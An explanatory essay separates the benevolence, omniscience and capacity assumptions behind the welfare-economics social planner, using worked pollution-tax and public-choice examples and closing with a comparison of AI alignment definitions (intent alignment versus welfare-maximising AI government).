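# Benevolence, omniscience and capacity: the three assumptions behind the textbook social planner, and which of them AI alignment addresses

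## What the textbook social planner is assumed to be

In welfare economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who allocates a whole economy's resources to maximize some measure of social welfare. Economists work out what the planner would choose, compare that with what markets or governments actually produce, and often recommend whatever policy would close the gap. Textbook chapters on pollution, public goods, taxation and saving use this method.

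The recommendation makes sense only if the planner wants what is good for society, knows everything that bears on the choice, and can carry the choice out. Economists have tended to assume all three at once, often without listing them. But a government, a central bank or an AI system could have one of these properties and lack the others. Work on AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, bears most directly on what the planner wants. Whether it also bears on the other two assumptions is hard to see without considering each one separately.

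### The planner's problem

Picture an economy of n people. An allocation, x, is a full description of who consumes what, who works how much and what the economy produces. Person i's well-being under that allocation is uᵢ(x). The planner's problem is then:

> choose x to maximise W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)), among all the x that resources and technology allow.

W is the welfare function, the rule that turns everyone's well-being into one measure of how well society does. Economists want such a rule because the least controversial standard, the Pareto principle, ranks few of the choices a government faces. Under that principle, a change improves society only if it makes every member better off, but most public policies hurt some groups to benefit others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out. The formula above is named after Abram Bergson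 and Paul Samuelson, who wanted complete and consistent rankings. Which W is right is a moral question, but one can take any W as given and ask what a planner would need to maximise it.

In a simple example, Ann and Bob share 100 sacks of grain. Ann's well-being from x sacks is √x. Bob has a larger family to feed, and his well-being from y sacks is 2√y. W is the sum of the two. The planner should move grain to whoever gains more from the next sack until the next sack is worth the same to both. That happens when Ann has 20 sacks and Bob has 80, where W is about 22.4. This is the first-best, the highest welfare attainable when only resources and technology limit the choice.

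If the planner does not know which of the two has the larger family, it can guess, which yields 22.4 when it is right and 17.9 when it is wrong, an average of 20.1. An even split yields 21.2 in either case, and the planner can do no better without knowing more. That figure is a second-best, meaning the highest welfare attainable when some further constraint, here missing information, cannot be removed. A missing instrument also lowers attainable welfare. If the planner knows Bob has the larger family, but all the grain is in Ann's barn and the planner's officials can move only 30 sacks, the best possible split is 70 for Ann and 30 for Bob, for a W of 19.3.

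The argument for the even split comes from Abba Lerner, who used it in *The Economics of Control* (1944) to defend equal incomes. In his review, *Lerner on the Economics of Control* (1947), Milton Friedman observed that the conclusion depends on not knowing how much satisfaction each person gets from income. If someone could find that out, the same reasoning would support inequality, possibly on an enormous scale. Friedman took this as a reason to doubt that total satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. A narrower lesson, which holds for any welfare function W, is that a change in what the planner knows can change what it ought to do, even when W stays fixed.

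The planner need not allocate goods directly. The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics connect its solution to what markets do. *Political economics and normative analysis* (Jennings and McLean, 2008) gives a version in which every competitive economy is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In the same version, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if the government first redistributes people's starting resources in the right way. In theory, society can therefore choose the distribution it wants, the government can adjust starting resources accordingly, and trade will produce that distribution without any loss of efficiency.

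Neither theorem fully applies to a real economy, where some firms have market power, some activities harm bystanders, and buyers and sellers know different things. The separation also needs lump-sum taxes, which stay the same whatever the taxpayer does, and Jennings and McLean regard these as infeasible. Governments instead tax earnings and purchases, which changes how people earn and buy, so redistribution reduces output. Much of the planner's use in public finance, the branch of economics that studies taxing and spending, starts with economists asking what a planner would do when markets fall short.

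### Three assumptions inside one problem

The formula above conceals most of what the planner needs. To bring it out, let θ stand for all the relevant facts: people's tastes, firms' costs, the available technology, and how everyone would respond to each policy. Let s be what the planner actually observes of θ. Let A be the set of actions open to the planner, and let g(a, θ) be the allocation that results when it takes action a and the facts are θ. Finally, let V be whatever the planner is really trying to maximise. The planner's problem now reads:

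> having observed s, choose a from A to maximise the expected value of V(x), where x = g(a, θ).

The textbook problem is the special case of the longer problem in which three assumptions hold. Benevolence means that V is W, so the planner's own objective is the welfare function. Omniscience means that the signal s reveals θ completely. Capacity means that for every allocation that resources and technology allow, A contains an action that brings it about.

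A mayor has to decide which streets to clear after a snowfall. If she sends the ploughs to her own street and then to her donors', benevolence has failed, and better maps would not correct that. She may instead want to reach the people who most need to get out, but every caller says the matter is urgent and she cannot tell who has a hospital appointment. In that case she lacks information, some of which callers have reason to distort. If she has the right list but the drivers skip the steep streets, or the council withholds overtime pay, her capacity has failed. The number of ploughs the town owns is a different kind of limit, a constraint of resources and technology that applies even to the first-best outcome.

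Caring about people may well prompt a planner to ask what they need, but it does not by itself give the planner that knowledge. *The Myth of Benevolence* illustrates this with two people trading. A may place real weight on B's well-being, but A's decision depends on A's own evaluation of how B is doing. B's evaluation cannot affect A's choice directly. In the notation above, setting V equal to W does not change s.

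The boundary between omniscience and capacity is less clear, because both involve how people react. Knowing that the drivers will go home at six is part of omniscience, while being able to keep them out later is part of capacity. Capacity also includes commitment, the power to bind one's own future choices, which a planner who acts over several years may need. Having authority today does not automatically provide that power. A mayor with every legal right to tow cars off the plough route may still be unable to convince anyone that she will do it.

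### How the assumptions came together

Holcombe's *Make Economics Policy-Relevant* traces the planner back about a century. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed judging a policy by comparing economic welfare with and without it. A planner is needed only when that comparison is used to recommend the policy, because somebody then has to adopt it for the stated reason and make it work. In 1928 Frank Ramsey stated a planner's problem explicitly when he asked how much a nation should save for later generations.

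In the 1930s the planner stopped being purely a device. Ludwig von Mises had claimed in 1922 that central planning cannot allocate resources rationally. Oskar Lange and Fred Taylor answered in 1938 with a scheme for a socialist economy in which, as Friedman describes it, individual productive units would play at competition and so reproduce the results of real competition. Lerner belonged to the same school, and his book makes the assumptions more explicit than most later work does. He assumed a government that "wishes to run society in the general social interest", which is benevolence, and that has the strength to override any sectional opposition, which is a good part of capacity.

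Lerner was warier of assuming that the planner knows everything. To allocate resources directly, he wrote, a ministry would have to know what was going on in every factory and how demand was changing from day to day, which would require "the Universal Mind of LaPlace" (an imagined intellect that knows the state of everything). He thought this impractical and turned to prices instead. His remedy for monopoly, however, seems to assume omniscience again. The government would guarantee to buy or sell unlimited amounts at a fixed price, so that no firm could influence the price. For this to work well, a "Board of Counterspeculation" would have to estimate the price that competition would have produced. Friedman found Lerner "quite sanguine" about the board's chances.

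The framework gained stature in 1954, when Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a competitive equilibrium exists. (Holcombe says they also proved it unique and stable, but they did not.) Their proof gave economists a precise ideal against which to define a market failure. The same year, Samuelson published his theory of public goods, such as national defence, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Samuelson wrote that, given enough knowledge, one could always find the optimal decision by scanning every attainable state of the world and picking the one that the welfare function ranks highest. He added: "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it."

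Samuelson stated the knowledge condition openly but left the other two implicit. His planner scans the possible states and ranks them only by the given welfare function, and he doesn't ask how it would reach the best state once it has found it. Holcombe objects that Samuelson called the paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" although it contains no account of how a government would succeed where the market had failed. Samuelson conceded a little the next year, when he called it "a" theory rather than "the" theory.

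### How critics separated them

Samuelson traced his own theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. An early objection to the planner also came from Scandinavia. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked how a parliament could spend money justly without relying on anyone's good intentions. He proposed voting on each project together with the taxes to pay for it, and requiring unanimity or near-unanimity. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) describes this proposal in detail.

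For example, a bridge might cost 90 and be worth 60, 30 and 20 to three residents, 110 in all. If they are charged 50, 25 and 15, each comes out ahead, so all three can vote yes. If the bridge were worth only 80 in total, no set of charges adding up to 90 could leave all three better off. Wicksell therefore treated a failure to find agreement as proof that the project was not worth its cost. The procedure does not need an official who is benevolent or who knows what the bridge is worth to each resident. Wicksell recognised that a minority with a veto can obstruct, but he also listed a privately motivated executive among the sources of political injustice, more than half a century before Samuelson's article.

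James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, made Wicksell's objection famous. In a 1977 paper that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces in part, he credited Wicksell with the remark that "most economists talk as if they are advising a benevolent despot." Buchanan went on to say that there is no such despot, only voters, legislators who act for the voters and for themselves, and bureaucrats who carry out policy decisions, "including some of their own". That last phrase concerns capacity as much as motive, because even an ideal legislature would hand its decisions to other people to carry out. Buchanan demanded that economists "postulate some model of the state" before they analyse policies, as quoted in UBS's *Who was James Buchanan?*. In public choice, the field that grew out of this, economists model voters, politicians and officials as pursuing their own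 ends, just as they model people in markets.

Friedman's attack on Lerner came earlier and addressed all three assumptions. Much of what looks like a programme in Lerner's book, he wrote, amounts to no more than urging the state to "behave correctly and intelligently", which requires both good motives and knowledge. He also considered whether managers of state firms could carry out Lerner's rule, which tells them to expand whenever an extra unit of labour or material yields more than it costs. Private entrepreneurs in competitive trades already try to follow that rule and have every incentive to get it right, yet many fail. Friedman said that managers must be able to act on their good intentions, and that their superiors need some way of telling whether they have.

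Friedman's strongest argument is about knowledge. Lerner wanted the government to spend more when total demand was too low and less when it was too high. Friedman asked how the government would know which was the case. The United States entered a sharp contraction in January 1920 that lasted until September 1921, and the National City Bank, which he counted among the best-informed observers of business, did not plainly recognise a serious recession until its letter of November 1920. Because a government also takes time to act, and its action takes time to have any effect, a well-meant stimulus may arrive during the next boom.

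Even a perfectly benevolent government can make the economy less stable if it is right only slightly more often than wrong, because its interventions add to the swings already under way. Suppose those swings have a standard deviation of 10 and the interventions have one of 5. If the two are uncorrelated, the total variance rises from 100 to 125. It falls below 100 only if their correlation is more negative than −0.25.

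Holcombe argues that government is not omniscient, not benevolent and not a dictator. He notes that the corrective taxes economists recommend depend on quantities nobody can observe directly, such as the external cost of pollution. On motives, he gives the familiar examples of politicians who time policy to elections and agencies that seek larger budgets. He also argues that no government decides as one person. Democracies decide through voters, parties and interest groups, and even dictators must pay off the soldiers and backers who keep them in office.

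"Not a dictator" is a looser category than the other two. It covers both the difficulty of combining many people's preferences into one ranking, which is a problem of choosing W, and the difficulty of getting one's way, which is a problem of capacity. It leaves out the drivers who skip the steep streets. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might still lack a working tax office. In the summary of the published version, Holcombe describes the government of economic theory as "able and eager" to correct market failures, and "able" describes capacity better than "dictator" does.

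### The planner as a benchmark

Many economists would accept nearly all of this and still use the planner, on the grounds that it was never a description of government. Jennings and McLean call the approach unrealistic but state the case for it fairly. Designing good policy is hard enough without considering political institutions, so it is not obviously foolish for economists to work out what the best attainable outcome looks like while political scientists study how institutions might get near it.

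Friedman criticized Lerner for unrealistic assumptions in 1947, but in 1953 he published the best-known argument in economics that theories may rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Das Milton Friedman Problem?* tries to reconcile the two arguments by reading each as an attack on his opponents from within their own position. At least for the planner, there is a simpler reconciliation. Whether an unrealistic assumption does harm depends on how it is used, and Lerner was using his to choose institutions.

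The planner is useful as a benchmark. Given a welfare function W, economists can compute the first-best and measure how far welfare under any actual arrangement falls below it. They can also work out which missing property reduces welfare most. For Ann and Bob, not knowing who had the larger family lowered welfare by about 1.1 units from the first-best, while being able to move only 30 sacks lowered it by about 3. A planner who could fix only one of these problems should therefore expand transport rather than collect data on family size.

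The fact that a market falls short of the benchmark does not by itself justify government action. Suppose trade alone would leave Ann with 70 sacks and Bob with 30. W is then 19.3, about 3 units below the first-best. But if Ann's cousin runs the redistribution office and leaves Bob with 10 sacks, W drops to 15.8. Buchanan's point, as Holcombe relays it, was that the fair comparison is between a real market and a real government, with the same allowance for ignorance and self-interest in both. This also limits what the critics can conclude, because showing that government lacks the planner's virtues does not show that the market does better. Holcombe concedes that corrective taxes or regulation may improve matters, though he regards this as conjecture.

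He also objects that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. He argues that people today are better off than their great-grandparents because of inventions such as jet aircraft and email, and hardly at all because the economy has moved closer to an efficient allocation of given resources. This seems right about static versions of the planner's problem. It is less damaging to the planner in general, since Ramsey's problem was about growth over time from the start, and an economist with a decent model of invention can include it in the technology constraint. Economists often lack such a model, which makes the first-best they compute a poor benchmark.

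If a government cannot meet one of the benchmark's first-best conditions, meeting the rest can lower welfare, a result economists call the theorem of the second best. The benchmark therefore does not justify a government in simply meeting whichever conditions it can.

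## One pollution tax with each assumption removed in turn

A tax on pollution is the standard example of a planner's policy. A factory owner deciding how much smoke to emit counts the cost of fuel and filters but ignores the neighbours' extra laundry costs. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, called such harms "uncharged disservices". For smoke, he listed damage to buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and extra artificial light. He proposed that the state tax activities that harm bystanders and pay "bounties" for activities that benefit them. Economists now call such a tax Pigouvian. In theory, its rate equals marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit of pollution.

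In a later chapter, which Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) quotes, Pigou wrote that a market failure makes only a prima facie case for government intervention. He doubted that any public authority would attain the ideal or even "whole-heartedly seek" it, since authorities are liable to ignorance, pressure from interest groups and corruption. He was therefore questioning both the planner's knowledge and its motives decades before public choice existed as a field.

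### The tax when all three assumptions hold

Suppose the factories in a town emit q tonnes of smoke a day. The figures that follow are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and come from no study. Emitting one more tonne saves the factories 100 − q dollars, because the first cuts in smoke are cheap and the last ones are expensive. The same tonne does q dollars of damage, because smoke hurts more when the air is already dirty. Added up over all the tonnes, the factories' benefit is 100q − q²/2 and the town's damage is q²/2. Welfare is the difference:

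> W = 100q − q²

With no policy, the factories emit until another tonne is worth nothing to them, at q = 100. Their benefit is then 5,000 and the damage is also 5,000, so W is zero. W is highest when one more tonne adds as much damage as benefit. Setting 100 − q equal to q gives q = 50, where W is 2,500. The loss from any other level is 2,500 − (100q − q²) = (q − 50)², so the loss with no policy is 2,500.

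If the planner charges t dollars a tonne, the factories keep emitting as long as another tonne saves them more than t. They stop where 100 − q = t. To bring emissions down to 50 tonnes, the planner must charge $50 a tonne, which is the marginal damage at the optimum. The factories pay $2,500 in tax, but a dollar has the same weight in W whether the treasury or a factory holds it, so the payment does not reduce W.

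### Taking away one assumption at a time

Suppose first that the planner's friends own the factories, so it counts only half the damage. It maximises 100q − q²/2 − q²/4 by setting 100 − q = q/2, which gives q = 66.7. It charges a tax of 33.3 and gets the emissions it wanted, but society loses 16.7², or about 278. A planner that counted the damage twice would choose q = 33.3 and cause the same loss. Small biases matter much less because the loss grows with the square of the error in emissions. A planner that counts 90% of the damage causes a loss of only about 7.

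Now suppose the planner has the right motives but doesn't know how expensive it is to cut smoke. One more tonne saves the factories either 120 − q or 80 − q, with equal probability, and the factories have reason to exaggerate if the planner asks them. The planner charges 50. If costs are high, the factories emit 70 tonnes when the best level is 60 (where 120 − q = q). If costs are low, they emit 30 when the best level is 40. Emissions are 10 tonnes off either way, for a loss of 100. A rate of t misses the best level by 60 − t tonnes in one case and 40 − t in the other. The loss is the square of the miss, so 50 is the single rate with the lowest average loss.

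Finally, suppose the planner is benevolent and fully informed, but inspectors miss 40% of every factory's smoke, so the factories pay only 60% of the tax they owe. A rate of 50 is then effectively 30. The factories emit until 100 − q = 30, at 70 tonnes, and the loss is 400. A planner that knew about the missed smoke could avoid the loss by charging 83.3, since 60% of that is 50. The example is therefore a failure of capacity only if something prevents the planner from charging the higher rate, such as a law that caps it at 50.

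The loss also depends on how the unpaid tax is spread across factories. Suppose the factories are identical, and 60% of them pay in full while the other 40% pay nothing. Emissions are again 70, but the loss rises from 400 to 700, because cutting 30 tonnes costs 450 when all the factories share the cuts equally and 750 when only 60% of them make any. The theorem of the second best applies here. If the planner cannot make the other 40% pay, it should charge the paying factories 62.5, which is more than the textbook rate, and the loss will still be 625.

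| What fails | Rate the factories face | Emissions | Loss | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy at all | 0 | 100 | 2,500 | A tax of 50 |
| Benevolence | 33.3 | 66.7 | 278 | A planner that counts all the damage |
| Omniscience | 50 | 70 or 30, when 60 or 40 is best | 100 | Knowledge of the factories' costs |
| Capacity | 30 | 70 | 400 | Better inspection or a higher legal cap |

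Each of these remedies works only on its own failure. A planner that counts only half the damage picks 66.7 even though it knows the factories' costs. Better inspection would not help an uninformed planner decide whether to charge 60 or 40.

The ranking of the losses, however, depends entirely on the numbers chosen. A planner that counted only a quarter of the damage would cause a loss of 900. If costs could be 40 dollars higher or lower than expected, instead of 20, the loss from ignorance would be 400. If 90% of the tax took effect, the loss from weak enforcement would be only 25. Finding out which failed assumption causes the largest loss in a real economy would require estimating all of these quantities for that economy. When two assumptions fail together, the total loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

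### Choosing between a tax and a quota

A planner that does not know the factories' costs could order them to emit 50 tonnes instead of taxing them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) found little basis for generally preferring prices to commands, as many economists do by instinct. With full knowledge, the two instruments give the same result, and setting the right price takes the same information as setting the right quantity. Leaving aside practical matters such as politics and enforcement, any advantage of one over the other must come from what the planner does not know.

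In the smoke example, a quota of 50 tonnes is 10 tonnes too strict when costs are high and 10 tonnes too loose when costs are low, because it does not respond to costs. The tax errs by the same amount in the opposite direction. It makes emissions respond too much to costs, because the factories weigh their costs against a fixed 50 dollars, while the damage from another tonne rises as they emit more. The loss is 100 in either case, so a well-meaning planner cannot reduce it by choosing one instrument over the other.

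The tie between the tax and the quota depends on the slopes. Let c be the rate at which the factories' marginal saving falls as emissions rise, and let b be the rate at which marginal damage rises. Suppose the marginal saving turns out to be s dollars higher than the planner expected. Emissions ought to rise by s/(b + c). Under a quota they do not rise at all, and under a tax they rise by s/c. The tax's overshoot is therefore b/c times the quota's shortfall, so the tax errs less than the quota when b is smaller than c and more when b is larger.

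Missing the best level by m tonnes costs ½(b + c)m². Taking the average over everything the costs might turn out to be gives Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a quota:

> Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the factories' marginal cost of cutting smoke. (Weitzman writes C″ for c and B″ for −b.) The formula is exact when the marginal curves are straight lines, as they are here, and an approximation otherwise. In the example, marginal costs are 20 above or below what the planner expects, so σ² is 400. Both slopes are 1, so Δ is zero.

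If every tonne did 50 dollars of damage however many the factories emitted, b would be zero. A tax of 50 would then always be right, while the quota would lose 200. If marginal damage rose twice as steeply as in the original example, but still equalled 50 dollars at 50 tonnes, the tax would lose about 267 and the quota about 67. Weitzman's example of steep damage is a river that slightly more pollution would make unfit for swimming. He also imagined a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering a price for flights might bring too few, which would be disastrous.

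Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula. If smoke turns out to be worse than the planner thought, the factories emit 50 tonnes under either instrument, and the loss is the same. This uncertainty matters only when costs and damage move together. Suppose a heatwave makes it expensive for a power station to cut output and also makes smog more harmful. A tax would then let emissions rise when they do more harm, which favours the quota.

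Having many polluters favours the tax. Suppose the town's factories form two equal groups whose costs vary independently. Half the time, cutting emissions is expensive for one group and cheap for the other. The tax then leads the first group to emit 35 tonnes and the second 15, which is exactly right, while a quota of 25 for each group loses 200. When both groups have the same costs, the tax and the quota still tie, so the tax is ahead by 100 on average. If the factories could trade their quotas, the two would tie again. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta 2020) recounts that John Dales proposed such a market in 1968.

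Weitzman acknowledged that Δ leaves out a planner's motives and powers. He noted that if an agency sets taxes while a legislature sets quotas, the tax may be easier to adjust but also more exposed to special interests. He also observed that pollution seeping from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A planner with weak inspectors might reasonably accept a lower Δ in return for a rule it can enforce.

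Instead of a flat tax or a fixed quota, a planner that knew the damage but not the costs could set the charge for each tonne equal to the harm it does, about a dollar for the first and 50 for the fiftieth. The factories would then stop at 60 or 40 tonnes, whichever was right, without the planner having to learn their costs. Weitzman saw no reason in principle to exclude such schedules, but he set them aside because simple messages are easier to understand and complicated ones are expensive. The schedule also requires the planner to know the damage at every level of emissions, including levels the town has never experienced.

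### Setting a tax without knowing the damage

Baumol and Oates (1971) wrote in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* that virtually every author admits nobody can calculate the ideal tax, but few make much of the point because it is obvious. Pollution comes from a huge number of activities and affects a huge number of people, and much of the harm is to health or to the look of a place, which is hard to value in money.

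The right tax rate is the marginal damage at the optimum, which nobody can observe until the economy gets there, so even a perfect measurement of today's damage would give the wrong tax. In Baumol and Oates's illustration, each unit of a factory's output now causes 50 cents of harm but would cause 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut smoke too far.

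In the smoke example, the same mistake would remove all the benefit of the tax. Marginal damage at 100 tonnes is 100, and a planner that charged that rate would stop emissions altogether and lose 2,500, as much as if it had done nothing. If it then measured again, it would find that the next tonne did almost no harm and drop the tax to zero, which would send emissions back to 100. The tax would alternate between 100 and zero forever. Baumol and Oates warned that adjusting a tax in this way might not converge, and here it converges only if marginal damage rises less steeply than the factories' marginal saving falls. Smaller steps would help. If the planner moved the rate only halfway, from 0 to 50, the tax would be correct at the first attempt. But the planner would still need a fresh estimate of marginal damage at every step, and Baumol and Oates did not believe officials could produce those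 quickly or easily.

They proposed giving up on the optimum. A political process would choose a standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in the city's air. The authority would tax emissions and raise the rate until the air met the standard. It would need to measure only pollution, not the money value of the harm. This method can also correct for weak enforcement. In the example with leaky inspection, an authority aiming at 50 tonnes would end up charging 83.3 without learning how much smoke its inspectors missed, provided the law allowed a rate that high.

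The tax also reaches the standard at the lowest possible cost. Every firm cuts until one more unit of reduction costs as much as the tax, so shifting the work from one firm to another cannot save anything. Ordering every firm to cut by half does not guarantee this. If factory A can cut smoke at a tenth of factory B's cost, A should do far more of the cutting, and the tax leads it to do so without the authority knowing either cost. Baumol and Oates cite an estimate by Allen Kneese and Blair Bower that uniform charges would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. Baumol and Oates's proof holds even if firms pursue growth or sales rather than profit, as long as they keep their costs down and cannot influence the tax rate or the prices of what they buy.

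The standard may still be wrong. If the town picks 50 tonnes without knowing the factories' costs, it loses 100 on average, the same as with a fixed quota, because adjusting a tax until emissions reach 50 tonnes has the same effect as a quota that divides the cuts efficiently among the factories. In a 1972 article that Berta quotes, Baumol conceded that the approach "sweeps those difficulties under the rug", though he thought it would be worse to let "councils of perfection" stop governments from acting. Holcombe draws on the same article to criticize corrective taxes, but Baumol concluded that governments should still charge polluters, aim at a target, and adjust as they learn.

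He and Oates did limit the advice. Changing the rate costs money, since firms may have to rebuild plant each time. They also wanted standards only where pollution clearly does serious harm and large reductions are fairly cheap. The smoke example easily meets that condition because unregulated damage cancels the whole benefit, so any standard between 0 and 100 tonnes is better than no policy. Where the harm is milder, a badly chosen standard can leave people worse off than before.

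The choice of standard also depends on the planner's motive. Baumol and Oates left that choice to politics. A planner that counts only half the damage would set the standard at 66.7 tonnes, causing the same loss of 278 as before.

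## Benevolence and how much of it AI alignment would supply

A planner that counts only half the damage from smoke sets the wrong tax, however good its data are. To judge how far real governments share this fault, economists need some idea of what governments want instead of social welfare. Public choice economists have proposed several alternative objectives, and each proposal relies on some condition that lets officials pursue the objective.

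### What governments might want instead

In 1980, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled government as a Leviathan, a single body that maximises its tax revenue. If the law forces it to spend a fixed share α of its revenue R on services that taxpayers want, it keeps (1 − α)R for its own purposes, so it gains by raising R. No official has to aim to maximise revenue for this to happen. Brennan and Buchanan compared government to a market, where people pursuing their own ends produce a result that none of them intended.

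Elections ought to prevent this, but Brennan and Buchanan doubted that they do. If there is $300 to divide among three voters, one party might promise each of them $100. A rival that announces its platform second can promise $101 to two of them and nothing to the third, win by two votes to one, and keep $98. If the parties announce at the same time, each can keep less, but each still gains by keeping something, because keeping a small amount lowers a party's chance of winning without eliminating it. Brennan and Buchanan offered the model less to describe government than to show a danger that a constitution should guard against.

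In the smoke example, a revenue-maximising government would happen to charge the right tax. A rate of t brings in t(100 − t) dollars, which is highest when t is $50. If smoke did only a quarter as much harm, the best level of emissions would be 80 tonnes and the best tax $20. The government would still charge $50, because damage to the neighbours does not affect its revenue. The loss would be about $563, compared with $250 if there were no tax.

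In William Niskanen's 1971 model, as Holcombe explains, officials in the agencies that carry out policy maximise their budgets much as firms maximise profits, and they end up producing too much. Suppose a town council pays a bureau to clean its streets. The first kilometre is worth almost $100 to the council, and each further kilometre is worth a dollar less than the one before. Cleaning a kilometre costs $60. The council would do best to buy 40 kilometres, which are worth $3,200 to it and cost $2,400.

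But only the bureau knows the cost, and it makes the council a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 kilometres for $4,800. That is exactly what 80 kilometres are worth to the council, so it has no reason to refuse. Output and budget have both doubled, and the council's gain of $800 has disappeared. An auditor would find nothing missing, since the bureau spends the money on cleaning streets. This result depends on the council not knowing the cost, as well as on the officials being self-interested. If the council knew the cost, it could order 40 kilometres, even though the officials would still want a bigger budget.

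In William Nordhaus's 1975 model, a government has reason to stimulate the economy before an election and tighten afterwards. Voters tend to re-elect a government when the economy is growing and unemployment is low, and a stimulus lowers unemployment fairly quickly but raises inflation only later. Suppose a stimulus brings society a benefit of 3 before the election and a harm of 5 after it. A benevolent planner would reject it, but a politician who gives the later harm half its true weight sees a net gain of 0.5 and goes ahead. The model depends on voters judging the government by recent conditions, because a boom just before an election would win few votes if they remembered the previous cycle.

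Some economists think self-interested politics works better than these models suggest. Holcombe cites Gary Becker, who in 1983 depicted the legislature as a marketplace that weighs the interests of a law's supporters and opponents. Holcombe also finds Donald Wittman's arguments for the efficiency of political decisions persuasive, although they count against his own view. If Becker and Wittman are right, a government might come close to the benevolent planner's policy without anyone in it being benevolent.

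### Looking for Leviathan in tax data

Brennan and Buchanan's model implies that dividing a country into many taxing authorities should hold taxes down, because a town that taxes too heavily loses its tax base when taxpayers can easily move to the next town. Wallace Oates looked for this pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, and the many studies that followed have had mixed results.

Some studies do find that more decentralised countries have smaller governments. Qiao, Ding and Liu's *Fiscal Decentralization and Government Size* finds this in data on 76 countries from 1972 to 2013. *Decentralization as a constraint to Leviathan* finds that the source of local money also matters. Government shrinks in the long run when local authorities raise more revenue themselves, as one would expect if the pressure comes from taxpayers who might leave.

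Neither finding shows that governments are Leviathans. A benevolent town can also lose taxpayers, so it too will cut taxes when its neighbours do, even if its residents would rather have better schools. Oates pointed out in a footnote that other models could produce the same pattern. The ambiguity matters for policy because competition between towns helps citizens if their governments are greedy but hurts them if their governments are benevolent.

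Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, tried to get round the problem by using separate information about motives. In their model, a government's objective is a weighted mix of welfare and revenue:

> V = (1 − λ)W + λR

A fully benevolent government has a λ of 0, a pure Leviathan has a λ of 1, and values in between represent partial benevolence. In the case where smoke does a quarter of the harm, a government with a λ of ½ would let the factories emit about 62 tonnes, and the loss would be about 213, compared with 563 under a pure Leviathan.

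The test relies on two side effects of a town's tax. When a town raises its rate, some of its tax base moves to other towns, which benefits them. The regional government also loses part of its own tax base, which hurts the whole region. A small town bears little of either effect, so it mostly ignores both. Ignoring the benefit to other towns leads it to tax too little, while ignoring the harm to the region leads it to tax too much. If small towns with benevolent governments charge higher taxes than large ones, the harm to the region must be the stronger effect. If small size does not raise taxes in the same way under less benevolent governments, competition must be restraining those governments.

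Switzerland suits this test because its municipalities set their own tax rates in very different ways. Brülhart and Jametti collected data on 365 municipalities from 1990 to 2009. In 256, citizens set taxes at town assemblies, and in 93 the municipal executive did so, sometimes subject to a referendum. Brülhart and Jametti treated assemblies and compulsory referendums as signs of a relatively benevolent government. Among municipalities with those institutions, smaller ones charged higher taxes. Where officials had more discretion, that relationship disappeared, as the Leviathan model predicts.

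The estimated effect of giving officials that freedom is modest in most places. Tax rates would be about 3% higher in a municipality with an average share of its canton's population, and 25% higher in the one with the largest share, where competition within the canton is weakest. Brülhart and Jametti expect larger effects in other countries, since Swiss officials have relatively little room to pursue their own ends.

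The finding depends on comparing otherwise similar municipalities. In the raw data, a married couple on a median income pays slightly less tax where officials have more freedom (3.45% of income, compared with 3.79%). Voting on taxes is also an imperfect measure of benevolence. Brülhart and Jametti cite a study of Sweden after 1919, where local elites often captured town meetings, which then spent less on public welfare than elected councils did. Even a fair vote follows the median voter's preference, which can lower W when a minority cares much more about the outcome. The Swiss evidence therefore supports the view that governments' motives differ and affect taxes, but not that every government is a Leviathan.

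### Two definitions of an aligned AI

Alignment might supply the benevolence that governments lack, since an AI system would not have to pursue re-election or a bigger budget, but this depends partly on what "aligned" means.

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment". He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Learning more would make the assistant more useful but, on this definition, no more aligned.

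Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get what its employer wanted. In the planner's notation, intent alignment makes V equal to the operator's objective. It does not change what the system observes (s) or the set of actions open to it (A).

Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and we cannot simply infer a system's motive from its training objective. He notes that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but that it would be wrong to say people are trying to maximise it. He still prefers a narrow definition because he thinks the other problems are less urgent and need different techniques.

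Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an AI as aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, now and in the future, with later welfare counting for somewhat less. They measure welfare by combining everyone's reported satisfaction into a single average, with a parameter that determines how far the average favours the worst-off. The effects of an action depend on how society really works, so a well-meaning system with a wrong view of the economy will choose the wrong actions and count as misaligned.

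Knowledge is therefore part of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment, so their proof that nearly aligned policies can exist assumes a sufficiently accurate world model, meaning one that predicts what state of the world will follow from an action. But their definition does not include capacity, because it compares only the actions people have delegated to the system, so an AI with no useful powers could be perfectly aligned in their sense.

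The planners in the smoke example show how the two definitions come apart. Here the operator is society, and what it wants is W.

| Planner | Is it trying to maximise W? | Does it take the best action open to it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-maximiser that charges 50 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Well-meaning planner that does not know the factories' costs | Yes | No | 100 |
| Well-meaning, informed planner with leaky inspection and a legal cap of 50 | Yes | Yes | 400 |
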